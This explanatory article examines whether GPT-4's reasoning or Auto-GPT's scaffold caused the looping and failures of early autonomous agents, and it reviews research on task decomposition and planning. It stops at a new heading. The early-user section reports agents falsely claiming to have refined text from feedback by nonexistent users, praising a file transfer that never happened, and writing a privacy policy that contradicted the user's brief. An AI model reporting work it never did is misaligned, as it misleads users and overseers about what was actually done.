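# Limits of GPT-4's task decomposition and reasoning in autonomous agents

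## Auto-GPT and the claim that GPT-4's reasoning limited it

Auto-GPT is an open-source program that runs a language model in a loop toward a goal that its user sets. Toran Bruce Richards, an Edinburgh developer and the founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. If the user asks for a website, for example, GPT-4 divides that goal into subtasks and chooses an action. The program carries out the action and returns the result to GPT-4, which chooses the next action, with no person directing each step. A language model working in this way is called an agent, and the software that supplies its prompts, memory and loop is called its scaffold.

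Auto-GPT gained 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days. Within the same fortnight, people were complaining that it got stuck in loops. Some critics blamed GPT-4, arguing that it could not break problems down or reason through them well enough to work alone. But the scaffold could also have caused the failures.

### GPT-4 and its context window

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It had trained the model on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then adjusted it using human judgements of its answers. The model generates its output one token at a time, each based on the text before it.

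Chain of thought, a technique that matters throughout the dispute, relies on that dependence. The model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to produce the answer. This often improves answers to problems with several steps.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which the prompt and the reply had to share. GPT-4 kept nothing from one call to the next, so if step 12 of a job depended on something found in step 3, the scaffold had to paste that finding back into the prompt.

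OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) set 23 October 2026 as the date for removing the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from the company's API, the paid interface through which other programs call its models. A table that a forum user compiled beneath the notice gives 26 March 2026 for the original March 2023 version. Nobody can now rerun the Auto-GPT of April 2023 through OpenAI's API on the model Richards built it for, so any verdict on GPT-4 has to rest on records from the time.

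### One turn of the loop

A user began by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Auto-GPT placed these at the head of a system message, the standing instructions that went to GPT-4 with every call. Lilian Weng (2023), then a researcher at OpenAI, reprinted the message in full. It told the model to decide independently and to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications". It gave a limit of about 4,000 words for short-term memory and advised saving important information to files immediately. It ruled out help from the user. And it listed 20 commands, the only actions the scaffold would carry out:

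| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Web | search Google; open a web page with a question about it |
| Files | write, read, append to, delete and search for files; copy a code repository |
| Code | analyse code; get improved code; write tests; run a Python file |
| Other agents | start, message, list and delete helper agents running on GPT-3.5, the cheaper predecessor of GPT-4 |
| Publishing | generate an image; send a tweet |
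| Control | do nothing; declare the task complete and shut down |

GPT-4 had to reply in JSON, a rigid text format that other programs can read. The reply contained a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan in short bullets, a criticism of the agent's own conduct, a summary to read out to the user, and exactly one command.

*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Han Xiao, 2023) includes such a reply from VueGPT, an agent whose role was to create web applications with Vue, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Its task was to build a to-do list website. Under "thoughts", GPT-4 proposed checking for a newer version of Vue, updating if there was one, and otherwise going on to build the site. Its reasoning was that the latest stable version would bring new features and bug fixes. The plan repeated the proposal in three bullets. The criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for "VueJS latest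 version update".

It is a sensible enough first move, though two of the plan's three lines concern version numbers and the third is the whole job.

The scaffold then stopped and waited for the user, who could type "y" to approve the command, "y -N" to approve the next N commands, "n" to quit, or feedback for the agent. A continuous mode skipped approval. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* advised against this mode in its notes, warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

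Xiao's example ends at the approval prompt. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, covers the steps that follow in a different run. A developer posting as stevenic carried out this run by hand, copying each prompt into GPT-4. The agent had to write a short story about flowers, and its first command was a search for types of flowers and their meanings. The result, a list running from white roses (purity) to yellow ones (jealousy), went into memory with GPT-4's reply. The scaffold built the next prompt from the system message, the contents of memory and the recent conversation, and ended it with an instruction to determine the next command. GPT-4 answered with a new set of fields, in which the research item was gone from the top of the plan and the next item, generating story ideas, had become the current step.

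GPT-4 therefore wrote a new plan at every turn. The reply format did not require the new plan to agree with the old one, and the agent could track its earlier actions only through the text that the scaffold inserted into the prompt. For longer runs, Auto-GPT could store its history in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the current situation. By default, it used an ordinary file on the user's computer.

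Stevenic also found bugs. Each reply from GPT-4 entered the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history, which wasted space in the context window. When GPT-4 started a helper agent to invent story ideas, the scaffold had no way to pass it the list of flower meanings. GPT-4 then wrote a Python program to pick the highest-rated idea because it had no command for simply recording a choice, so Stevenic added one. He also removed the helper agents, reasoning that GPT-4 could make all their decisions in the main loop, and the number of model calls fell by about half. He could not remove the "reasoning" field without causing problems, because it served as the chain of thought, but he had doubts about the "criticism" field.

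None of these repairs changed GPT-4. They reflect one developer's experience on a couple of toy tasks, but they are a reason not to attribute every Auto-GPT failure to the model.

### What early users found

Avram Piltch tried Auto-GPT for Tom's Hardware in April 2023. In his most successful session, he asked an agent to write a three-page website for a fictional web design firm, and it produced three HTML files after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He had told the agent that the firm neither collected nor sold user data, but the privacy policy it wrote said the firm might collect "several types of personal information". The agent also invented a team of experienced developers for the home page.

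The agent's invented actions were stranger than its invented facts. During the website job, its output referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer", or uploading files to a server, although Piltch knew of no upload function in Auto-GPT and had given it no login. In another session, on a Windows tutorial, GPT-4 proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users. About ten seconds after Piltch approved this, the agent reported that it had refined the text based on their feedback. The text had barely changed, and there had been no users. Piltch conceded that his brief was thin and that a human designer would have asked him questions, but Auto-GPT had no command for doing so.

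The other common complaint was that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops. New Atlas' *The insane promise*, written about a month after release, called the initial plans "often extremely impressive" but found the execution much less so. An agent asked to find campfire songs chose five, swapped one without mentioning it, and saved the song sheets in disorganized files. Then it started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. A second agent, asked to find technology stories, began repeating Google searches almost immediately. A third worked on a birthday card for ten minutes and returned the reviewer's own text with three short bullet points on what the card might look like. The reviewer had not yet seen an agent finish a job. Xiao cited Twitter posts from people who had left Auto-GPT running all night and found it still looping in the morning.

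Similar programs had similar problems. The best known was BabyAGI, by the venture investor Yohei Nakajima. When Piltch asked it for five Windows guides, it wrote the first, replaced its whole task list, and started again at number one. The Vancouver developer Sully Omar built an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, but it started researching shoelaces instead. "They get confused," he told Fast Company Middle East for its article *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, explaining that the agents could not tell that they had already done something and were going in a loop.

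Users also reported successes. Omar posted on 7 April that Auto-GPT had built him a website in under three minutes. The New Atlas reviewer looked at similar sites and found a contact form on a coloured background. Kahn (2023) wrote in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that users had posted videos of agents prospecting for sales, and that several had agents write, test and debug software. Joshua Browder, the head of the consumer-rights company DoNotPay, reported that an agent with access to his bank account had saved him $217.85, though the New Atlas reviewer suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of the work.

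People post runs that are impressive or funny. No one in that first month counted how many runs of a given task succeeded, so the stories are not enough to estimate a success rate. They do show what kinds of failure occurred, and that people working separately encountered the same kinds.

### What a run cost

Looping was a bigger problem because every step cost money. For GPT-4 with the 8,000-token window, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. Xiao assumed that every step filled the window, with 80% of it used for the prompt. Each step would then cost $0.288, made up of $0.192 for 6,400 tokens of prompt and $0.096 for 1,600 tokens of reply. At 50 steps, which he took as a typical length for a small task, the total came to $14.40. Auto-GPT also could not save a successful run as a reusable procedure, so someone who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas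 recipe and then wanted one for Thanksgiving had to pay for the whole chain of steps again.

This is a worst case, and actual bills were far lower. The song-finding agent made 94 requests for about 45 cents. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, reports that one user spent under 20 cents in a couple of hours of testing Auto-GPT, mainly on restaurant reservations in Lyon.

At GPT-4's price, 45 cents would cover 15,000 prompt tokens and no replies, or about 160 tokens for each of the 94 requests. The system message alone was several hundred words long, so most of the requests cannot have been full turns of the loop on GPT-4. They most likely went to GPT-3.5, which Auto-GPT used for summaries and helper agents, and which also ran the entire program in a special mode for people without access to GPT-4. Piltch's estimate of "part of a penny" per request also suggests this. Some of the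 evidence that people cited against GPT-4's reasoning in the spring of 2023 therefore probably came, at least partly, from a weaker model.

### Xiao's diagnosis and the other views

Xiao, writing for the AI company Jina on 13 April, two weeks after the release, gave the clearest explanation of the loops. He compared Auto-GPT to a programmer working in a very small programming language whose only instructions are the agent's commands. Success then depends on how much the language can express and how well GPT-4 can decompose the task into it. In his examples, writing the strategy game StarCraft in Python is hard, even though Python is powerful, because the task is hard to decompose. Writing a messaging app in a version of BASIC with no networking functions is hopeless, however good the programmer is.

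He judged that Auto-GPT fell short on both counts. Its commands covered only a narrow range of tasks. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, but its reasoning was "far from perfect", and he then named four faults in how such models divide problems. In his conclusion, he still listed reasoning first among the causes but omitted the shortage of commands.

Jina labelled the article "Opinion", and it contains no measurements of Auto-GPT's performance. Xiao did not try a different model in the same scaffold or give GPT-4 a longer list of commands. Either test would have begun to separate his two factors. He based his diagnosis on the source code, other people's posts and the one printed step from VueGPT. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but he did not test it.

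Weng reached a compatible view in June, based on a survey of many agent systems. She listed long-term planning and task decomposition among their limitations, and noted that language models struggle to adjust a plan when they hit unexpected errors. But she also listed the finite context window and the unreliability of natural language as a link between a model and its tools. She observed that much of Auto-GPT's code only parsed the model's replies.

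Dan Chen, who read the code on behalf of the venture firm Sequoia, concluded in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that the agents were limited more by their rudimentary ability to act than by their reasoning, which he called "pretty good". In his example, an agent tries to open a tweet, receives the error "403: Unauthorized", and doesn't consider that logging in might help. The example supports both explanations. Auto-GPT's list had no command for logging in to a website, which is a gap in the scaffold, but the agent also failed to work out what was missing, as a person would have, which is a failure of reasoning. Chen ended by asking for better models as well, to deal with "frequent gaps in logic".

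Richards had started from nearly the opposite belief to Xiao's. He told the magazine Motherboard that existing models struggled with long-term planning and could not refine their approach on their own. Auto-GPT was meant to fix this and "apply GPT4's reasoning to broader, more complex problems". On this view, GPT-4 could already reason but lacked a loop, a memory and some tools. The project's own notes were more guarded, saying that the program might not perform well in complex business settings and asking users to share their results if it did.

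Others were hopeful for different reasons. Omar expected developers to improve the scaffold by finding "guardrails" that would keep an agent on its task. Piltch expected agents to improve when the language models did, in effect endorsing Xiao's second factor. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called agents the next "killer app" while noting that neither Auto-GPT nor BabyAGI involved training models. The investor Nathan Benaich saw an exciting opportunity, but told Kahn that much would depend on how robust the agents proved across the long tail of tasks people would give them.

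### The argument in premises

No single critic laid the case out in full. Put together from Xiao, Weng and the early reviews, it runs as follows:

1. To reach a goal unattended, an agent must decompose it into steps that it can carry out with the commands it has.
2. GPT-4 decomposed goals, planned and reasoned unreliably.
3. Errors accumulate, so the chance of finishing falls as the number of steps grows.
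4. The agent did not reliably catch its errors, and so did not stop them from accumulating.
5. Therefore the model, more than the scaffold, capped what Auto-GPT could complete.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it doesn't specify who does the decomposing. A programmer can fix the steps in advance, and a richer set of commands leaves less to decompose. VueGPT, for example, would have needed a good deal less planning if a single command had set up a working web project. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about GPT-4, and it combines abilities that a model might not have together, since it might divide a job well and still do the parts badly. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 mostly by arithmetic, as long as one uncorrected error can spoil the whole job.

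Premise 4 matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. People constantly make mistakes in long projects, but they still finish because they notice their mistakes. Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 for self-criticism at every turn, and the responses ranged from VueGPT's "None" to a favourable review of a file transfer that never happened.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because it is a comparison and they describe only one side of it. It also requires assuming that a better scaffold around the same GPT-4 would have helped less than a better model in the same scaffold. Stevenic's repairs are a small reason to doubt this assumption, since a prompt that leaves out the flower meanings would handicap any model. An experiment that changed either the model or the scaffold while holding the other fixed would settle the question, but nobody had run one on Auto-GPT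 when the critics wrote.

The word "cap" is also ambiguous. It could mean a fixed ceiling, a length or difficulty beyond which GPT-4 could never complete a task however often one tried, or it could mean a success rate that falls as tasks grow but never reaches zero. If an agent finishes a given job one time in ten, a user can run it repeatedly and keep the good result. On Xiao's worst-case figures, the user would spend an average of $144 per success, and would also have to identify the good result. Cheaper tokens or an automatic check on the output would then make the agent useful without any improvement in its reasoning, but neither would help against a fixed ceiling. Distinguishing the two requires running the same task many times and then doing the same with longer tasks, but the reviewers of spring 2023 mostly tried each job only once.

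## Dividing a goal into subtasks

Decomposition means dividing a goal into subtasks whose results together achieve it. Researchers have found ways to test it separately from planning and reasoning. A model can be good at one of the three and poor at another, although critics of Auto-GPT tended to mention them together.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, write the division like this:

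g₀, g₁, …, gₙ = decompose(E, g; Θ, P)

Here g is the goal and E is the environment in which the agent acts. Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed, and P for the prompt. A separate operation then turns each subgoal into a sequence of actions:

pᵢ = (a₀, a₁, …, aₘ) = sub-plan(E, gᵢ; Θ, P)

Auto-GPT normally used GPT-4 for both operations, so Θ was the same in both lines. Several experiments have separated the two abilities by having one model divide the goal and another carry out the subtasks.

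A good division meets four conditions:

- The subtasks cover the goal, leaving out nothing that the result needs.
- Each subtask is one that the agent, or whatever tool or helper receives it, can carry out.
- A subtask that needs another's result comes after it and receives that result.
- The results fit together into what the user asked for.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a model that assigns subtasks to specialised agents. Their conditions for a good division are completeness (the subtasks cover the goal), solvability (an agent can carry out each subtask) and non-redundancy (no subtask duplicates another or does irrelevant work). *EffGen* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on small models, sets numerical thresholds for similar conditions: a good division covers more than 90% of the distinct requirements in a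 request, and its subtasks score between 4 and 7 for complexity.

Planning is the narrower task of choosing and ordering actions so that each is possible when it is taken and together they achieve the goal. The test set PlanBench measures this ability. Reasoning here means working out the answer to a single subtask. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between dividing a question and answering it with the example "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" The question divides into finding each man's age and comparing the two. A reader can divide it without having heard of either footballer, but answering it requires knowledge about them.

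### Ten museums

Suppose a user asks Auto-GPT for a table of the founding years of a country's ten most visited museums. A good division would be:

1. Find the latest ranking of the country's museums by number of visitors and write down the top ten names.
2. For each name, find the founding year and note the page that gives it.
3. Put the names and years into a table and save it.
4. Check that the table has ten rows with one year each, and search again for anything missing.

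Auto-GPT's web and file commands were enough for all of this. The ten lookups do not depend on each other, but all of them need the list of names. The names also make the results easy to recombine, because each year belongs beside one name. However, a museum may have one date for its collection and another for its building, so it is better to decide which to use before the lookups start. Otherwise, the column may mix two kinds of year.

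Here is a bad division of the same goal:

1. Research the country's museums.
2. Gather the founding years of the most popular ones.
3. Analyse the data for accuracy.
4. Compile the findings.

A person given this list could ignore most of it and still do the task. Auto-GPT would probably stall on the first line. No command performs "research", so the agent would run a search, get a page of links, and have no way to tell whether the research was complete. Since GPT-4 wrote a new plan at every turn, "research the country's museums" could be the first item in the next plan too, and in the one after that. If the agent did move on, it would have no list of ten names, and it would collect years for whichever museums the search had turned up. "Analyse the data for accuracy" could lead to the kind of step that Piltch saw, where the agent reported feedback from users who did not exist.

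### Dividing before the work or during it

Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways to divide a goal into subtasks. In decomposition-first methods, the model lists all the subgoals and then works through them. In interleaved methods, it sets one or two subgoals, acts, and looks at the result before setting more. In their view, a list made in advance keeps the subtasks tied to the original goal, but one error can make the whole task fail unless the list can be revised. They say interleaving lets the agent adjust to what it finds, but the model may drift away from the goal over a long run. Auto-GPT, which replanned after every command, used the interleaved method and risked drifting.

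Unlike the museum table, debugging does not suit division in advance. If a calendar program shows every appointment one day early, the plan "Reproduce the fault, find its cause, correct it, run the tests again" covers the goal in the right order, but it barely helps because nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the cause. The fault might be in the code that reads dates, in a time-zone setting or in the database. A programmer can check the date halfway through the program to learn which half contains the fault, but can't identify the next subtask until seeing the result.

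*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023) describes a household version of this problem, in which an agent has to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The step "find a mug" may take one action or a search of every cupboard, and the agent can't know which when it writes its plan.

Experiments comparing the two methods have not shown that either is clearly better. Wu and colleagues tested both with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 65.1% with subquestions fixed in advance and 62.9% when it chose each one after answering the last, and the second method used more than twice as many tokens. But these problems give all the information at the start, so the model has nothing new to discover as it works.

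*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test for agents. It used 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, that five models without an explicit plan had failed in all 25 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 9.5% of these tasks at least once in five runs when it wrote a new plan at every step, against 5.7% when it followed a fixed list of subgoals. The fixed list was more consistent, succeeding in 53% of runs on the tasks it solved at least once, against 39% for replanning. Multiplying each method's two figures gives overall success rates of 3.0% for the fixed list and 3.7% for replanning, a small difference. The replanning agents often went into loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too early. Auto-GPT's users had complained of similar problems in 2023.

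### Xiao's four faults: poor division

Xiao named four faults in how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide problems: they divide them poorly, stop dividing at the wrong point, lack context, and solve the same subproblem more than once. Xiao gave no example of any of them, but later research and one experiment from before GPT-4 are relevant to all four.

That experiment, from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), suggests that division can be the easy part. In response to a first prompt, the model lists simpler subproblems. It then solves them in order through further prompts, each of which includes its earlier answers. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. For lists of twelve words, a version of GPT-3 was right 31.8% of the time with chain of thought and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting.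 It made no errors in dividing the lists, and most of its mistakes came in combining the results. For example, when it had to add "w" to "dte", it answered "dte".

The gain was larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of moves. On commands that called for longer series than usual, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 99.7%. However, Zhou and colleagues had given the model eight worked examples of how to divide commands. They established that a model can apply a method of division it is given. Auto-GPT's users gave GPT-4 only a goal, so it had to work out for itself how to divide that goal into subtasks.

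Wu and colleagues gave the two jobs to different models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Vicuna-13B. They also used DROP, a set of questions about written passages.

| Model that divides | Model that solves | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 28.5 | 20.9 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna as the solver lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points. Replacing it as the divider lowered the score by two points on GSM8K and about nine on DROP. With GPT-4 as the solver, the GSM8K score stayed between 88.5% and 91.5% whichever model divided the questions, even though Vicuna's subquestions were often useless. For a question about how many field goals two teams had kicked, for example, Vicuna suggested asking which teams had played. The solver also saw the original question,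 so it could presumably ignore a bad division.

Dividing was also easier to teach than solving. Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna on GPT-3.5's subquestions, and it learned to divide problems about as well as GPT-3.5. When they trained it to solve the subquestions instead, it scored only 49.0% on GSM8K. They think dividing is easier to teach because it takes less knowledge.

These results weaken the view that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't divide goals into subtasks, but they do not refute it. Wu and colleagues did not use GPT-4 to divide the problems, they allowed at most three subquestions per problem, and their tasks required no actions. They say the method still needs testing on agents.

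Other evidence supports Xiao. Li and colleagues write that when a model divides a task from a prompt alone, the result often falls short on solvability, completeness and non-redundancy. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports a manual check of failed runs in three agent systems. Decomposition errors made up 34.48% of the failures of AutoGen-Code, a system for writing code. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 29 failures, ten of them decomposition errors. The other two systems, SWE-Agent, which repairs software, and RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults, had none, but this may understate their problems with decomposition. An agent that chooses each action after seeing the last result may never write down a division of the task, so its mistakes are classified as something else. Over a quarter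 of SWE-Agent's failures, for instance, were "localization errors", which in debugging roughly means that it looked in the wrong place.

### Stopping at the wrong step

Xiao borrowed the term "base case" from divide-and-conquer algorithms, which split a problem into smaller ones until none needs further splitting. For an agent, the base case is the atomic step, a subtask small enough to carry out directly, and how small that is depends on who or what carries it out.

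Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much tin to add to 100 kg of copper to lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. A search agent may answer the step "Determine the melting point of tin and copper" badly because it concerns two substances at once, in which case the step has to be split in two. A person with a reference book would not need the split. Whether a step is atomic therefore depends on what the executor, the model or tool that carries it out, can do. A model that divides a goal into steps needs information about the executor's abilities and cannot simply learn a list of atomic steps.

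In ADaPT, the method that Prasad and colleagues proposed, an executor first attempts the whole task and reports "task completed" or "task failed". A planner divides the task, usually into three to five subtasks, only if the executor fails. The planner joins the subtasks with AND if the agent needs all of them, or with OR if any one will do, as when a mug might be on the countertop or in the cabinet. The executor then attempts each subtask, and the planner divides any that fail, down to a set depth.

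Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and recipes for making objects in the style of the game Minecraft (TextCraft). The figures are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act step by step, with no separate planner | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
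| Fix a plan in advance | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The fixed plan did not improve results on ALFWorld and worsened them on WebShop. If the executor couldn't complete one subtask, the whole attempt failed. On TextCraft recipes with three levels of ingredients, ADaPT raised the success rate from 1.8% to 38.7%, and it divided these recipes into more levels of subtasks than it did recipes with two levels.

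ADaPT also raised GPT-4's success rate by up to 37 points. Only the scaffold changed, so at least some of GPT-4's apparent limit in these games came from how the software had it divide work. However, ADaPT relies on the executor to report whether it has succeeded. Those reports closely matched the real outcomes in these games, but they plainly would not have in Piltch's sessions.

Prasad and colleagues also paired a planner and an executor from different model families. LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, completed 20.4% of a set of ALFWorld tasks alone and 43.3% when GPT-3.5 divided the tasks for it. GPT-3.5 completed 38.4% alone and 58.3% with its own divisions. Division added about 23 points for LLaMA and about 20 for GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5 as the planner in both cases, the better executor scored 15 points higher. Division helped much more here than Wu and colleagues found, probably because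 a strong model can often solve a school mathematics problem without dividing it, while these executors often could not complete the chores without help. Prasad and colleagues did not report results for a weak planner with a strong executor, which would have shown how much the quality of the division mattered, as opposed to having one at all.

### Missing context and repeated work

Xiao used "missing context" to mean that a model knows only what it learned in training and may lack the domain knowledge needed to divide a task well. For agents, it matters at least as much when information the agent has already found never reaches the subtask that needs it. For example, Stevenic's helper agent had to invent flower stories without the flower meanings because of a fault in the scaffold.

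The same loss can happen whenever several agents share a job, because each must summarize what it knows in messages to the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a game that requires long sequences of dependent steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination, which uses up a fixed budget and fragments the reasoning, so lost context is only part of the explanation. On this evidence, a team suits the ten museum lookups but probably not the tracing of the calendar fault.

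MAST, a common classification of agent failures, has 14 types. According to *MASIF* (2026), Cemri and colleagues based it on 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. In their data, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reproduces, repeating a step accounted for 15.7% of the failures, going ahead without asking for clarification 6.8%, and losing the conversation history just 2.8%.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applies the classification to agents that investigate problems. Among these, repeating a step was the most common failure with every model, which seems to support Xiao's claim that models solve the same subproblem again and again. Repetition is unlikely to make a run fail by itself, though, since with Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition is a normal part of exploring. The rest can come from how the goal was divided,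 since Li and colleagues list redundancy among the common weaknesses of plans made from a prompt alone. It can also arise during the work, when an agent loses track of what it has already finished, as Omar said of his shoe researcher.

### Arkoudas's regress

Some defenders of GPT-4 conceded that it could not reliably calculate or prove theorems, and proposed using it only as a planner that would divide a problem and send the parts to specialised tools. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, names AutoGPT as a product of this idea and argues that the idea is circular, because the planner must work out where to divide the problem, which tool should get each part and how to combine the results. "Planning itself requires reasoning," he writes, so a model that cannot reason does not avoid the need to do so by delegating.

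He also argues from the theory of computation that planning is PSPACE-complete, even with a fixed set of tools whose behaviour is fully specified. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. With incomplete knowledge of the world, he says, planning is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every case.

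The circularity is a problem only if dividing a problem is about as hard as solving it, and dividing is often much easier. One can divide the museum task without knowing any founding dates, and the model that Zhou and colleagues tested divided its word lists perfectly but usually failed to solve the long ones in one go. If each division produces easier problems, the regress ends. Arkoudas's argument is stronger for problems like debugging, where knowing how to divide the problem takes much of the understanding needed to fix it. He makes a similar point in his conclusions, where he says the real challenge is harder problems that need the right formulation and repeated calls to other systems.

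The complexity result concerns the worst cases in a very general class of problems. The museum task is much simpler, with ten independent lookups that all depend on one list. Arkoudas grants that real examples of hard problems often have a structure that lets clever algorithms solve them, and that people are not oracles either. The result also applies to every algorithm, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 got lost while making a birthday card, which people manage all the time. His case against GPT-4 in particular has to rest on the problems he gave it, and those test reasoning within a single subtask.

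### How well newer models divide work

Recent models score well on dividing requests into tasks. In *PCTD* (2026), three language models graded how other models rewrote users' requests and divided them. MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ChatGPT-5.0 scored between 4.17 and 4.36 out of 5. But the grading covered only the text of each division, and the bad museum list would also read quite well to someone who didn't have to carry it out.

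Task divisions score lower in tests where agents carry them out. Zambrano and colleagues tried every pairing of three models as planner and executor on their 158 hard WebArena tasks. In the best pairing, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed plans written by GPT-4.1-mini and solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs. When Gemini followed its own plans in the same format, it solved 5.7%. Across all pairings and plan formats, agents solved 45 of the tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues credit planning for this, since agents without plans had solved none. But repeated attempts probably explain some of the successes. Each task had 195 further attempts, and a task with a 2% chance of success per attempt would go unsolved in the original 25 attempts about 60% of the time.

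Dividing a goal well is also of little use if the agent abandons the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models that wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary step-by-step loop. On a set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but to only 6% of those with more than ten. When the software enforced the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The structure that worked best on ALFWorld carries out several plans and keeps the most promising result, so part of the gain there may not come from following a plan more closely. The models were also poor at choosing which structure suited a task. In every case, always using the best single structure for each benchmark would have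 produced better results than letting the model choose.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that the quality of the division matters. It makes each model an orchestrator, which divides a task, gives the parts to a pool of cheaper models and assembles the answer, but may not do any of the work itself. One of its eight tasks, Wide Search, is much like the museum example, since the agents have to fill in a table from the web. The cheaper models scored at most 8.1 out of 100 when they worked alone. The same pool scored 11.3 under Qwen3-30B, a small orchestrator, and 38.7 under GPT-5.4. Since the workers were the same, the difference came from how the orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results.

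Gao and colleagues also had a model grade those three jobs separately. Combining the results got the lowest marks, and it was also the step where the GPT-3 model had dropped its "w" in 2022. The task closest to debugging, finding the cause of a system failure from its logs and measurements, remained much harder. GPT-5.4 again had the best score, at 10 out of 100. It would probably have done better with direct access to the evidence, because under the rules the orchestrator couldn't see part of the task or follow up a clue itself.

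## Choosing and ordering steps that work together

A list of subtasks can cover a goal and still be impossible to carry out, because one step undoes another or needs something that no earlier step supplies. Planning is the easiest to measure of the abilities that critics of Auto-GPT doubted. Researchers had studied it long before language models existed, so they already had an exact definition of a correct plan and software that could check one without human judgement.

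### What makes a plan valid

The simplest kind of problem in this field is the classical planning problem, which consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and the goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. The domain lists the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects).

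Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built a test set for language models on this definition. In symbols, an agent can carry out action a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the action then produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the final state contains the goal. This definition assumes that actions always succeed, that the planner knows the whole state, and that only the planner changes it, so it leaves out much of what an agent on the web has to deal with.

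The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves coloured blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time, and it can only move a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. In one PlanBench problem, the red block sits on the blue one and the yellow block sits on the orange one. The goal is to have orange on top of red. Four steps are enough:

| Step | What must be true first | What changes |
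|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | the hand holds yellow | yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | the hand holds orange; red is clear | orange is on red; the hand is empty |

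GPT-4's answer to this problem had six steps. After putting down yellow, it also took red off blue and set it on the table before stacking orange on red. Those two steps were pointless but broke no rule, so the answer counted as correct.

A shorter plan would be to unstack the yellow block from the orange one, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red one. It fails at the second step because the hand is still holding the yellow block, even though the plan reads well, arguably better than GPT-4's. A person following it would put the yellow block down without thinking and might never notice the missing step.

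### GPT-4 on blocks and parcels

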